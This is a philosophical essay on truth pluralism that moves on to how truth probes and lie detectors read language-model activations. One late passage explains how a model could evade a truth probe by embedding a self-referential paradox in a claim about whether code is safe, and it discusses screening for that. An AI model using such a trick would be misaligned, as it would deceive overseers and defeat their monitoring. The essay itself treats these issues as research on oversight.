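The argument is obviously valid. On the standard definition, this means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and philosophers often say that a valid argument "preserves" truth. But suppose the first premise, "This cat is wet", is true because it corresponds to the facts, while the second, "This cat is funny", is true because it is superassertible, or lastingly justifiable. The argument can't preserve correspondence, because the second premise doesn't have it, and superassertibility isn't what makes the first premise true. It is therefore unclear which kind of truth the argument preserves.

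Reasoning that combines different subjects is hardest to explain for pluralists who think the word "true" is ambiguous, because an argument is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through. Crispin Wright avoids this problem by holding that there is one concept of truth, but he still has to say which property passes from the premises to the conclusion.

Cotnoir (2013), in *Validity for Strong Pluralists*, describes the three options that Tappolet considered for pluralists. They can deny that arguments that combine different subjects are valid, accept a general truth property that these arguments preserve, or change the definition of validity. The first option is hard to believe. If pluralists accept a general truth property, Tappolet asks, "why isn't it the only one we need?" She would rather give up pluralism than change the definition of validity.

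The problem also arises without the word "and". Cotnoir's example is this argument: torture is wrong; the United States tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib; therefore, the United States did something wrong. The conclusion is simply a moral claim, but it depends on a factual one.

Gamester (2019), in *Logic, logical form and the disunity of truth*, replies that we should not take "preserve" literally. An argument with contradictory premises counts as valid, although its premises can never all be true and so have no truth to pass on. Validity requires only that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true, and this can hold even if each sentence is true in its own way. A property shared by all the premises would not be enough either. They all have the property of being premises in the argument, for example, but the conclusion usually doesn't.

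Gamester's reply seems right about any one argument. But the definition of validity has to cover all arguments at once, and it uses the single word "true" for all of them. The reply also assumes that "wet and funny" is true in some way, which pluralists still have to explain.

### What makes "wet and funny" true

Timothy Williamson raised this second problem, the problem of mixed compounds, in 1994, and Tappolet developed it in 2000. "This cat is wet and funny" can't be true by correspondence if there are no comic facts for it to match, and it can't be true just by being superassertible if a cat's wetness is a matter of correspondence.

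Tappolet objects to the suggestion that the sentence might be true in some third way. She argues that a conjunction, two sentences joined by "and", is true if and only if both its parts are true. If the whole is true in a third way, its parts must be too, so that way of being true covers sentences about both wetness and comedy.

Douglas Edwards rejects this last step. He points out that someone who thinks truth is always correspondence to fact might doubt that there are conjunctive facts, such as the fact that the cat is wet and asleep, beyond the two simpler facts. They could still say that "The cat is wet and asleep" is true because each part corresponds to a fact. Similarly, the "wet and funny" sentence could be true because its parts are true, even if they aren't true in the same way as the whole.

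In *Generic truth and mixed conjunctions*, Cotnoir (2009) argues that to cover every mixture of subjects, this third way of being true would have to be something like "each part has the truth property of its own domain". But all simple truths share the feature of having the truth property of their own domain, so Edwards is committed to a general truth property after all. The definition also covers only conjunctions of simple sentences. "The cat is wet, and it is funny and badly treated" contains a conjunction within a conjunction, so it would need another truth property, and longer sentences would need still more.

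Gamester accepts that there are infinitely many such properties, one for each logical form. Wrenn (2020), in *Alethic Pluralism and Logical Form*, replies that a definition with several clauses need not define several things. Your ancestors are your parents and the ancestors of your ancestors. That definition has two clauses, but being an ancestor is a single relation, which your mother and your great-grandmother both bear to you. We can define truth in the same way:

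- A simple sentence is true if and only if it has the truth property of its domain.
- A conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are true.
- A disjunction, which joins two sentences with "or", is true if and only if at least one part is true.
- A negation is true if and only if the sentence it negates is not true.

Wrenn's version uses correspondence in its opening clause, but the clause above lets the truth property vary by domain. The clause above makes the two simple sentences about the cat true, and the clause for conjunctions then makes "wet and funny" true. The definition explains how the combined sentence can be true without requiring a special truth property for sentences that mix physics and comedy.

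Monists can't take these clauses for granted either, because a single truth property might not behave as logic requires. Gamester points out that a disjunction can be superassertible when neither of its parts is. For example, we can justify saying that the number of dinosaurs alive at some past moment was odd or even, but we probably can't justify saying which. If truth were superassertibility in every domain, a disjunction could be true without either part being true.

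### Generalisations and the aim of inquiry

Suppose a witness says that the road was icy, that the driver was drunk and that driving drunk is wrong. Someone who trusts her can endorse all three claims without knowing what they were, by saying "Everything she said is true." If he later learns that she said the driver was drunk, he can conclude that the driver was drunk. The same reasoning works for the moral claim.

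Lynch argues that generalisations such as "everything God believes is true" make no sense if "true" has a different meaning for each subject. A believer who says this means that all of God's beliefs are true in the same sense, not that each is true in one sense or another. Lynch contrasts this with his own joke that everything President Bush says is funny, which deliberately uses "funny" to mean both comic and suspicious.

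According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright has explored the reply that a generalisation is true if and only if everything it covers is true in the appropriate way. This gives the right result for the witness. But it also describes a condition that all her claims meet, so pluralists have to explain why that condition isn't a general kind of truth.

Lynch's other argument is that inquiry has a single aim and therefore needs a single truth property. Wright replies that the concept of truth supplies the aim, and the comparison between truth and winning supports him. Someone who wants to win every game she plays has one aim, although what counts as winning varies by game. Her single aim shows that we need a general notion of winning, but not that winning has a nature beyond what each game's rules provide.

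Still, this argument requires more of the shared property than the arguments from logic do. If the value of inquiry comes from a property that all truths share, that property must be worth pursuing. A property could satisfy all the rules for "and", "or" and "not" without being worth pursuing.

### A general property made from the local ones

The simplest reply to Tappolet is to accept a general truth property, which a sentence has if it has any of the local truth properties. Together with Wrenn's clauses for compounds, this solves the three logical problems. Both premises about the cat and the conclusion have the general property, and "Everything she said is true" attributes it to everything the witness said.

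Cotnoir's 2009 paper also answers Tappolet's question about why we would need any truth properties besides the general one. The general property is defined in terms of the local ones, so it can't replace them. Similarly, defining the property of being either an apple or a number doesn't remove the difference between apples and numbers.

A pluralist who gives this reply gives up strong pluralism and is left with a moderate pluralism, in which the property all truths share may be very thin. It is hard to believe that inquirers care whether their beliefs have some property on a list, unless the properties are on the list for a good reason.

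In Lynch's functionalism, each local property is on the list because it plays the truth role. Valid arguments then preserve the general property of having some property that plays this role. Lynch admits that this means "we can't be pluralist all the way".

By 2008 he doubted that local properties relate to truth by playing a role. Whether a particular piece of metal can work as a corkscrew is contingent, since it depends on the nature of corks and the laws of physics. But if superassertibility is a way of being true, it is so necessarily, and we could not discover this in a laboratory. His later theory, on which local properties "manifest" truth, makes the general property more substantial. For mixed compounds, however, he says that truth manifests itself, because the truth of the parts is enough to make the whole true. The general property therefore has to apply to "wet and funny" without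 relying on any local property of the whole sentence.

### Cotnoir's logic without a common truth property

In a 2013 paper, Cotnoir tries to account for validity without a general truth property. One reason to want such an account is the liar paradox. If "This sentence is not true" is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. In classical logic, a truth predicate would therefore lead to a contradiction if it applied to every sentence by the rule that "p" is true if and only if p. Cotnoir suggests that this may be a reason to doubt that general truth exists.

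Cotnoir gives a sentence a separate value for each domain rather than a single value of true or false. A 1 means the sentence has that domain's truth property, and a 0 means it is false there. A conjunction gets a 1 in a domain only if both parts have a 1 there, a disjunction gets a 1 if at least one part does, and a negation swaps 1s and 0s. With only two domains, the values for the cat are as follows.

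| Sentence | Physical domain | Comic domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cat is wet | 1 | 0 |
| The cat is funny | 0 | 1 |
| The cat is wet and funny | 0 | 0 |
| The cat is wet or funny | 1 | 1 |
| The cat is not wet | 0 | 1 |

To test an argument, we join its premises into one conjunction and compare that conjunction with the conclusion, domain by domain:

The argument is valid if and only if, on every permitted assignment of values, premises ≤ conclusion in every domain.

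In the argument about the wet and funny cat, the conjunction of the premises has the same values as the conclusion on every assignment, so the argument is valid. "The cat is funny" does not follow from "The cat is wet", because in the physical domain the premise has a 1 and the conclusion has a 0. Cotnoir proves that an argument passes this test exactly when it is valid in classical propositional logic. The test uses every local truth property equally. The repeated 1s don't represent a common property, since we could use a different symbol in each column.

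One objection is that anything seems to follow from "wet and funny", because it has a 0 in both domains. Cotnoir answers that validity depends on an argument's form, not its subject matter, so we have to consider every assignment, including those that treat both sentences as physical truths. On such an assignment, their conjunction has a 1 in the physical domain and an unrelated conclusion may have a 0 there, so the conclusion does not follow.

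The answer works, but the table shows a more serious problem. On the assignment that describes the actual cat, both premises are true and the conclusion is true in neither domain, so it has the same values as "The cat is wet and not wet". Cotnoir's test correctly separates valid arguments from invalid ones, but it doesn't explain how this valid argument gets from true premises to a true conclusion.

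Cotnoir treats mixed compounds as a separate problem and refers to a solution sketched in the 2009 paper. That solution makes a true conjunction true in every way that either of its parts is true. This would give "wet and funny" a 1 in both domains, which contradicts the table, so the two solutions can't be combined as they stand.

The table also makes "The cat is not wet" true in the comic domain, which is absurd. Cotnoir offers another version with a third value, ½, for sentences undefined in a domain. This removes the absurdity, but "wet and funny" is undefined in both domains, and "p or not p" is no longer a law of logic.

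### Truth as a device for generalising

In *A Quasi-Deflationary Solution to the Problems of Mixed Inferences and Mixed Compounds* (*Inquiry*, 2024), Zhang accepts several substantial truth properties for simple sentences but adopts a deflationist account of the word "true" in generalisations. On that account, the word doesn't refer to any substantial property and merely lets us say many things at once.

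We don't need to mention truth to state when the argument about the cat is valid. It is valid if and only if, necessarily, if this cat is wet and this cat is funny, then this cat is wet and funny. We could do the same for any other argument. We need the word "true" only to cover all arguments in one definition, just as we need it to endorse everything the witness said. The definition therefore requires only that, for each sentence, "p" is true if and only if p, not that the premises and conclusion share a substantial truth property.

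Zhang also argues that strong pluralists have to read generalisations this way. "Every truth is true" is plainly correct, but it would be false if "true" referred to the truth property of a particular domain, because truths in other domains lack that property.

For simple sentences, Zhang derives the rule about "p" by matching each truth property with a kind of meaning. For example, correspondence matches sentences whose words stand for things in the world, and another truth property might match sentences whose meaning consists in the conditions under which we may assert them. The parts of "wet and funny" have different kinds of meaning, so no single substantial property matches the whole. Zhang concludes that mixed compounds are true only in the deflationary sense.

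This is a large concession, because pluralists usually claim that substantial truth explains things, such as why people with true beliefs tend to get what they want. Zhang replies that we can explain these things by the truth of a compound sentence's parts. Suppose Charles believes that his hammer is in the basement or the bedroom, looks in both places and finds it. We can explain his success by the truth of whichever part of his belief was true, so we don't need to assume that the "or" sentence has a substantial truth property of its own.

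The solution avoids the odd values in Cotnoir's table, but it depends on the controversial claim that there are several kinds of meaning for simple sentences. It also gives strong pluralists a notion of truth that applies to every subject. They can deny that this notion picks out a substantial property, but they still need the notion.

### How much logic requires

In *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, Strollo (2024) argues that strong pluralists have a problem even with arguments that stay within one subject. A valid argument about cats preserves correspondence, and a valid argument about jokes preserves superassertibility. If these properties have nothing in common, the two arguments are valid in different ways, and logicians are wrong to think they study a single property, validity. Gamester's reply doesn't help, because it explains how each argument can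 be valid without explaining what valid arguments have in common.

One of Strollo's solutions is to turn each argument into a single "if … then" sentence. The argument about the cat becomes "If this cat is wet and this cat is funny, then this cat is wet and funny." All such sentences are compounds, so they could share a truth property reserved for compounds, even if simple sentences have different ones. Another solution borrows from logics with more than two truth values. Logicians call some of these values "designated" and require valid arguments to preserve designation. Tappolet thinks designation is just general truth, while Strollo argues that the two can differ. Both solutions unify validity through something common to all subjects, whether or not we call it truth.

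The arguments from logic therefore establish that we need some common standard for assessing sentences on every subject and their combinations, but not that this standard has a hidden nature, as water does. Wrenn's clauses or Zhang's deflationary use of "true" could provide the standard. Those who want a more substantial common property have to show that it explains something else, such as why we should seek true beliefs or why such beliefs help us to act successfully. Lynch himself saw the difficulty with the second explanation. If Charles finds his hammer because his belief corresponds to the facts, it is unclear what we would add by saying that the belief also has a more general property of truth.

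## What a single truth signal would have to be

Researchers who train probes want to know how a language model keeps track of the sentences it takes to be true. No philosophical theory of truth settles that, because such theories are about what makes a sentence true. Even a proof that all truth is correspondence would not show which of a model's activations to examine. A lie detector also has to find beliefs, including false ones, so researchers need an account of what makes a pattern of activations a belief.

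### Four standards for a belief

Two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards. Suppose researchers have found a candidate representation in a model and a way to decode it, such as a probe. The representation is belief-like to the extent that it has the following features:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
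- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent with one another, stay the same when we reword a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same representation, decoded in the same way, works in every domain.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, as a person relies on beliefs, in working out what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a criterion, even though people can believe falsehoods, because an interpreter needs a starting point. Someone who meets a speaker of an unknown language begins by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. She needs this assumption to work out what the speaker's words mean and where the speaker is mistaken. Researchers likewise begin with questions that a model almost certainly gets right, and hope to use the same method later to find its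 errors.

Many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on easy questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, which had been trained on sentences without negations. When they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

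Requiring coherence rules out some of these false candidates. If a method finds a strong belief that Paris is in France, it should find an equally strong disbelief in "Paris is not in France". It should give the same result for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A probe that handled geography and literature separately but failed on their combination would have a problem similar to that of the wet and funny cat.

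But coherence alone is too weak a requirement. Most Westerners' opinions are also fairly coherent, so a probe trained only for consistency, like the one Burns and colleagues built, might detect those opinions instead of the model's.

The use requirement is that the representation affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella out into the rain, rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push its activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of a supposed truth direction, and the model recommends the newspaper instead. That would be evidence that the model had been relying on the direction. Such tests are hard to design in general, because behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. True beliefs help both an honest model and one that is trying to deceive someone, but the two models produce different text.

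Accuracy and use resemble two conditions that philosophers often place on mental representations in general, which are that they carry information about the world and that they affect behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models meet both. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could identify from its activations whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs in the full sense, which is a good reason to speak of "belief-like" representations.

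Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training on diverse data produced truth directions consistent across domains, but how much this shows depends on what uniformity requires.

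### Uniformity as a practical requirement

A probe that works for statements about the sizes of numbers but not for statements about the locations of cities fails the uniformity standard. So does a probe whose output we have to reverse for some subjects. If a model stored truth along a single line but put true statements at one end for geography and at the other for arithmetic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two decoding schemes.

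At one extreme, a single direction at one layer of a model would represent truth for every sentence. At the other, no direction would do so consistently even within a very narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between. Marks and Tegmark found that statements about cities and their negations can have different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as weak evidence against a uniform representation of truth.

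The ordinary idea of belief doesn't require uniformity. A person's brain might store beliefs about faces and beliefs about algebra in different ways, and she would still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. It makes a representation useful to us because researchers could apply a probe developed on subjects they can check to subjects they can't.

This requirement concerns usefulness, so whether a model meets it can depend on our methods. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers, perhaps because a model has to assess "A" and "B" before it can assess "A and B". A probe fixed at one layer would miss some of the model's beliefs about these sentences, but a method that predicted the right layer for each sentence could find them all. Herrmann and Levinstein would then call the representation highly uniform.

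Oddly, this means a model could acquire a belief-like representation without changing, just because someone invented a better probe. Herrmann and Levinstein can accept that because they are asking when it is fruitful to treat a representation as a belief. They also allow that a model might track truth piecemeal. They think such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

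A model could lie about both its medical knowledge and its knowledge of its own code, even if it kept them in different formats. If we failed to find a common format, we would have more trouble detecting the lies, but the model would not be any more honest.

Overseers therefore need a single method, which can use many representations of truth as long as it includes a rule for finding the right one, even on subjects with no labelled examples. The argument from fragmentation is too strict in requiring a single representation.

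### What theories of truth suggest about models

We might naturally expect a model's representations to reflect the nature of truth, whatever that turns out to be. In the table, "feature" means any pattern in the activations that carries a particular piece of information.

| If truth is … | … one might expect a model to have |
| --- | --- |
| One property (strong monism) | One feature that separates true from false on every subject |
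| A role that different properties fill (Lynch's functionalism) | Domain-specific features that feed into a shared one |
| Several properties with nothing in common (strong pluralism) | Separate features only |
| Nothing beyond the rule that "p" is true if and only if p (deflationism) | No truth feature, so that the model treats "It is true that snow is white" just like "Snow is white" |

These are reasonable guesses, but none of them follows from the theory beside it.

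Truth might be one property that we detect in many ways. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes what a claim has to match from the routes by which the facts can correct it, and the routes that matter most in mathematics differ from those that matter most in a laboratory. Even if "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" and "There are infinitely many primes" are both true by correspondence, a chemist would check the first with an assay and a mathematician would check the second with a proof. A model that learned to assess the two kinds of claim from different clues could end up with two features for one property.

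Conversely, a model might record several kinds of truth in one format, just as a teacher can put the same tick beside a correct sum and a graceful line of verse for quite different reasons.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) show in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* that models record what a person believes and what is real in the same way. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it's red", and asked either what Anna thinks or what colour the cup is. The models stored both colours in the same kind of slot, a small set of directions that doesn't indicate whether a colour is Anna's belief or the real one. A separate set of directions, active where the question appears, selected which colour to report.

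To test this, the researchers found the slot using questions about Anna's belief, then replaced its contents while asking about reality. They also did the reverse. In three models from different developers, the replacement moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the new colour. According to a companion paper, *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, models use the same format for fictional and counterfactual situations, even though different components write the real value and the alternative one.

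The slots hold colours rather than verdicts of true or false, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about truth directions. But it shows that representations can share a format without encoding the same property. It also suggests that a lie detector that read such a slot without checking which question the model was answering could mistake a character's belief for the model's own.

Deflationism doesn't imply that a search for truth directions will fail. Deflationists deny that truth has a hidden nature, but they can still accept that people have beliefs. To answer questions well, a model has to rely on some sentences and reject others. A probe might detect whatever distinguishes the two, and a lie detector built on that probe wouldn't need truth to have a hidden nature.

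Functionalists about truth recognise that a role can have several occupants. *Truth in English and elsewhere* explains that exactly one property, many or none might satisfy the truisms about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards define a role for belief in much the same way, and a model might contain one representation that fills it, many or none. But the number of truth properties doesn't determine the number of representations, so experiments that count truth directions can't decide between monism and pluralism, and arguments for either view can't predict what the experiments will find.

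### A separate axis for each task

An example with invented numbers shows what fragmentation would prevent. Suppose a model performs k tasks and has a separate truth axis for each, with all the axes at right angles. When the model reads a statement from one task, the activation on that task's axis averages +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while the activations on the other axes average zero. Each axis also has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

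With this kind of noise, we can calculate a probe's AUROC from the difference between the scores of a random true statement and a random false one:

AUROC = Φ(average difference ÷ standard deviation of the difference)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a number drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x.

A task's own probe uses only that task's axis. True statements score +1 on average and false ones −1, so the average difference is 2. Each score has a variance of 1, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

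Now suppose we want a single linear probe for all k tasks. If the tasks matter equally, the best one adds up the activations on all k axes. The average difference is still 2, because only one axis carries the signal for any given statement. But the probe picks up noise from every axis, so the standard deviation of the difference rises to √(2k). The AUROC becomes Φ(2/√(2k)) = Φ(√(2/k)).

| Detector | AUROC with 4 tasks | AUROC with 16 tasks |
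| --- | --- | --- |
| A task's own probe, on that task | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Summed probe, on a task it includes | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Summed probe, on an unseen task with its own axis | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Detector that identifies the task, then reads its axis | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The summed probe gets worse as we add tasks, and it performs at chance on an unseen task because it gives no weight to the axis that carries that task's truth signal. A detector that identifies the task first avoids the extra noise. Identifying the task may well be easy, since the words of a sentence usually reveal its subject. Even if the detector used the wrong axis for one statement in ten, and so read only noise on those statements, its AUROC would fall only to about 0.89.

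That detector still needs every task's axis in advance, so it can't help with an unseen task. It also has the pluralists' difficulty with domains, since it is unclear which axis to read for a mixed sentence such as "Causing pain is bad". Compounds such as "The cat is wet and funny" are easier, because the detector could score each part on its own axis and combine the results by the usual rule for "and".

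The summed probe does badly here partly because the noise is so large. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, a summed probe for 16 tasks would score 0.92. A single linear probe can therefore work on the tasks used to build it even when their truth directions are at right angles, but it still scores 0.5 on a new task whose truth direction is at right angles to all of theirs.

This complicates the finding that training on diverse data yields a direction that works across domains, which both Mendozza and Søgaard and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* report. In the example, training on all the tasks together would yield such a direction even though the tasks have nothing in common. The summed direction resembles the property that critics construct for strong pluralists by joining all the local truth properties with "or". It covers the tasks included in training, but we can't expect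 it to cover any others. Researchers have to test a direction on tasks left out of its training to find out whether it captures something more general.

Tasks can share a truth signal even when their truth directions are nearly at right angles. Suppose we add one common axis, on which true statements average +0.3 and false ones −0.3, whatever the task. The best probes for any two tasks would still be about 85° apart, because each would rely mainly on its own task's axis. But a probe that used only the common axis would have an AUROC of 0.66 on every task, including unseen ones. With this much noise it would be a poor lie detector, but it would detect a real shared signal, which researchers could easily miss if they measured only the angles.

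### When an axis is reversed

A linear probe does worse when two domains encode truth in opposite directions on the same axis than when they use separate axes. Suppose geography and arithmetic share an axis, but true statements average +1 in geography and −1 in arithmetic. A probe that treats higher values as true has an AUROC of 0.92 on geography and 0.08 on arithmetic. Reversing the probe swaps the two figures.

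No other choice of weights helps. If the probe gives this axis weight w, true statements score on average 2w higher than false ones in geography and 2w lower in arithmetic, so the two AUROCs always add up to 1 and average 0.5. Giving weight to an axis that records the subject would shift all the arithmetic scores by the same amount, without changing their order. Less noise doesn't help either, because with almost none the probe would be nearly perfect on one subject and almost always wrong on the other.

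A detector that identifies the subject and reverses the score for arithmetic would keep its AUROC of 0.92 on both subjects. It would no longer be a linear probe, because the sign of one weight would depend on another part of the activations. This dependence is also why Herrmann and Levinstein count a flipped direction as a different decoding scheme. Someone who knows only the scheme for geography cannot tell whether to reverse the score on a new subject, and a wrong guess would make the detector pass lies and flag honest statements.

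In a real model, a reversal might also mean that the axis doesn't represent truth. Marks and Tegmark's probes for probable text did worse than chance on negated statements. Someone who mistook such a probe for a truth probe would think the model had reversed its code for truth, when the probe was tracking probability. A test of use could help tell these cases apart. If steering along the axis changes the model's verdicts in opposite directions for the two subjects, the model may have two codes.

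### Tarski's limit

Even a model with one perfectly uniform truth direction couldn't give us a probe that was right about every sentence. Abel Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction* (2026), shows this with a sentence about the probe itself:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

The probe is wrong whichever way it scores the sentence, because the sentence is true if the probe scores it as false, and false if the probe scores it as true.

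Jansma, who studies complex systems at the University of Amsterdam, adapts the argument from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a truth predicate that applies correctly to all of its own sentences. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", shows why. Jansma argues that no probe we can define will capture truth exactly for a language that can describe the probe and its scores, as English can.

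Jansma also tried the sentence on a real probe, which he trained on a small model's (Qwen3.5-4B) activations for 120 labelled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly and erred only on arithmetic. On self-referring sentences like the one above, its scores varied widely and made no obvious sense. It did well on "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the problem. The test is tiny, and Jansma offers it only as an illustration. The argument doesn't depend on it, because any score for the sentence would be wrong.

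Letting truth come in degrees between 0 and 1 resolves the liar paradox but not a close variant of it. If the liar sentence has a truth score of x, then what it states, that it is not true, has a score of 1 − x. These must be equal, so x = 0.5, which is consistent. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5." If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is simply true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0. We could ban sentences that draw such sharp lines, but then the language could no longer describe exact scores.

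The argument counts against every possible method of detecting all truths, although Jansma's title suggests an objection to directions in particular. As Jansma notes, it applies whether the probe projects activations onto a single direction or is a more complicated classifier. It also applies to a detector that uses a different probe for every domain, because we can write a sentence about that detector's verdict. The argument therefore has no bearing on whether models have one truth direction or many.

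A lie detector has to detect beliefs, and Tarski's argument doesn't carry over to them. Suppose a detector is always right about a model's beliefs, and consider the sentence "The belief detector reports that the model does not believe this sentence". If the model believes the sentence, the detector reports that it does, so the sentence is false and the model has a false belief. If the model does not believe the sentence, the detector reports that it doesn't, so the sentence is true and the model has failed to believe a truth. Either way the model is imperfect, but the detector is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* makes the related point that the original puzzle, despite its name, concerns truth and not the intentions involved in lying.

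Real probes learn from labels that record truth, so they might still give strange scores to paradoxical sentences. This would seldom matter, because ordinary lies are about drugs, money or computer code, not about the detector. Jansma thinks truth probes could greatly help people understand models and notice misbehaviour early. He points out that mathematicians have made progress for decades despite knowing that mathematical truth is undefinable in Tarski's sense.

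To evade a truth probe, a model could hide a paradox inside a useful claim, such as "Either this code is safe or the truth probe scores this sentence as false." If the code is safe, the sentence is true. If the code is unsafe, the sentence is true exactly when the probe scores it as false, so the probe can't score it correctly.

Screening out such sentences automatically might be difficult. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, asked a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to sort 85 statements into four classes. Gemma recognised 31 of 32 paradoxes, but it also mislabelled 8 of 17 coherent statements and half of the contradictions as paradoxes. A larger model might do better, but it would be simpler for overseers to refuse the "either … or" sentence and ask the model they oversee to state outright whether the code is safe.

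## Why a model might learn one representation of truth or several

A language model learns from text, so how many representations of truth it learns should depend partly on how people write. If the word "true" meant one thing in geography and another in comedy, a model would need both meanings to predict how people use it. Which true and false statements appear together might matter even more, because most true sentences don't contain the word "true".

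### The word "true"

Some words change their meaning with context. "Bank" has two unrelated meanings, "book" has related ones (a novel or a printed copy of it), and "I" refers to whoever is speaking. The philosopher Max Kölbel thinks that "true" varies too. People may reply "That's true" to "Chaplin is funny", yet many would also accept that statements about what is funny cannot be true or false. Kölbel concludes that "true" has an undemanding sense, which covers such statements, and a more demanding one for factual statements.

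Mankowitz's *One “True” Meaning* (2024) reviews attempts to confirm such claims with five tests for changes of meaning. The philosophers Boscolo and Pravato had applied three of these tests to Chaplin.

| Test | A word that varies | "True" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can we affirm and deny it in one breath? | "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" can make sense | "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" sounds contradictory |
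| Does using it once for two things sound odd? | "ATM machines are found in banks, and water voles are too" sounds like a joke | "That Chaplin is funny and that Chaplin died in 1977 are true" sounds normal |
| Does a familiar relation link its meanings? | A printed book is a copy of the novel | No such relation is apparent |
| How many things can it mean? | "I" can refer to any speaker | Speakers notice only one meaning |
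| Can someone else's use of the same sentence be false when mine is true? | Yes, for "I am a philosopher" | Nobody has found a convincing example |

Kölbel's evidence is weak because the context may change between the two remarks about Chaplin. The remarks sound contradictory when we combine them in a single sentence, as in the first row.

The tests are limited because they rely mostly on philosophers' sense of what sounds right, and because a word with closely related meanings can pass the second one. For example, "Yemi heard of the book and picked it up at the library" sounds fine, although Yemi heard of a work and picked up a copy. The results are therefore strong evidence against an ambiguity like that of "bank" but weaker evidence against a subtle one. Mankowitz adds that people who use an ambiguous word sometimes have to choose a meaning, and nobody seems to notice doing so with "true".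 Some philosophers still want a second sense of "true" for liar sentences, but ordinary text contains few of those.

### Surveys of ordinary speakers

Surveys have produced messier results. In a 2022 study by Reuter and Brun, which Mankowitz discusses, participants read that Robert says Jill is at a party because she told him she would go, but she has changed her plans and isn't there. About 60% of participants called Robert's statement "true". In a second version, Robert says the same thing because he has forgotten that Jill said she would stay away, and she turns up after all. About 65% called that statement "true". Reuter and Brun suggest that some people use "true" for what matches the facts and others for what fits the available evidence.

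Mankowitz replies that a divided response could also come from confusion about the task. Only one of the study's four results differed from an even split, and only marginally. Even if Reuter and Brun are right, people would be disagreeing about a single everyday fact, which doesn't support the pluralist claim that truth varies with the subject matter.

In *Truth in English and elsewhere*, Wyatt argues that functionalists about truth need survey data, whatever the results. Lynch's truisms are supposed to be things that ordinary people are disposed to believe. His evidence that people believe them was his own impression and the agreement of philosophers such as Aristotle, which is weak support for a claim about ordinary people.

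In a 2013 study, Barnard and Ulatowski asked 200 English speakers how far they agreed that "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true". Participants first read a short story. After one about a tourist in Germany who believes that asking for "der Stadtplan" will get her a city map, men's agreement averaged 3.56 on a five-point scale and women's 2.60. Wyatt thinks that English speakers may therefore have more than one concept of truth, though only 40 people responded to that story.

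Wyatt's other example is Akan, a language spoken in Ghana. According to the philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, Akan uses one expression, meaning "it is so", for both "true" and "fact". In Akan, "True propositions correspond to facts" therefore becomes close to "What is so coincides with what is so", and Wiredu doubts that anyone thinking in Akan would take it for a theory of truth. Nobody had surveyed Akan speakers about this when Wyatt wrote.

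Wyatt defends functionalism by applying it to each concept of truth separately. Functionalists would collect the truisms for each group of speakers and look for the property, or properties, that satisfy them. Several concepts might pick out the same property. On this approach, functionalism still works as a method, but functionalists can no longer assume there is a single truth role for everyone.

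Even if "true" means the same thing in geography as in ethics, and none of these findings suggests otherwise, a model may not learn a single truth direction. To continue a sentence about Paris, it needs to know about Paris, but it doesn't need to know what "true" means. It could detect errors about cities in one way and errors in sums in another, and translate both into the word "false" only when someone asks. However, a common signal could help the model learn the vocabulary that subjects share. People write "That's right" and "contrary to popular belief" about every subject, and a model with one signal for truth could learn to use these phrases once instead of separately for each subject.

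### Why tracking truth helps to predict text

A stronger reason for a model to represent truth is that a text containing one false statement is more likely to contain others. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. It simplifies an earlier proposal in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) that models learn to recognise groups of reliable and unreliable writers.

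To check whether falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, because the labels record how the article presents an event, not whether its statements are true. For example, if an article correctly reports that two companies did not merge, the merger is marked "false" even though the report is true.

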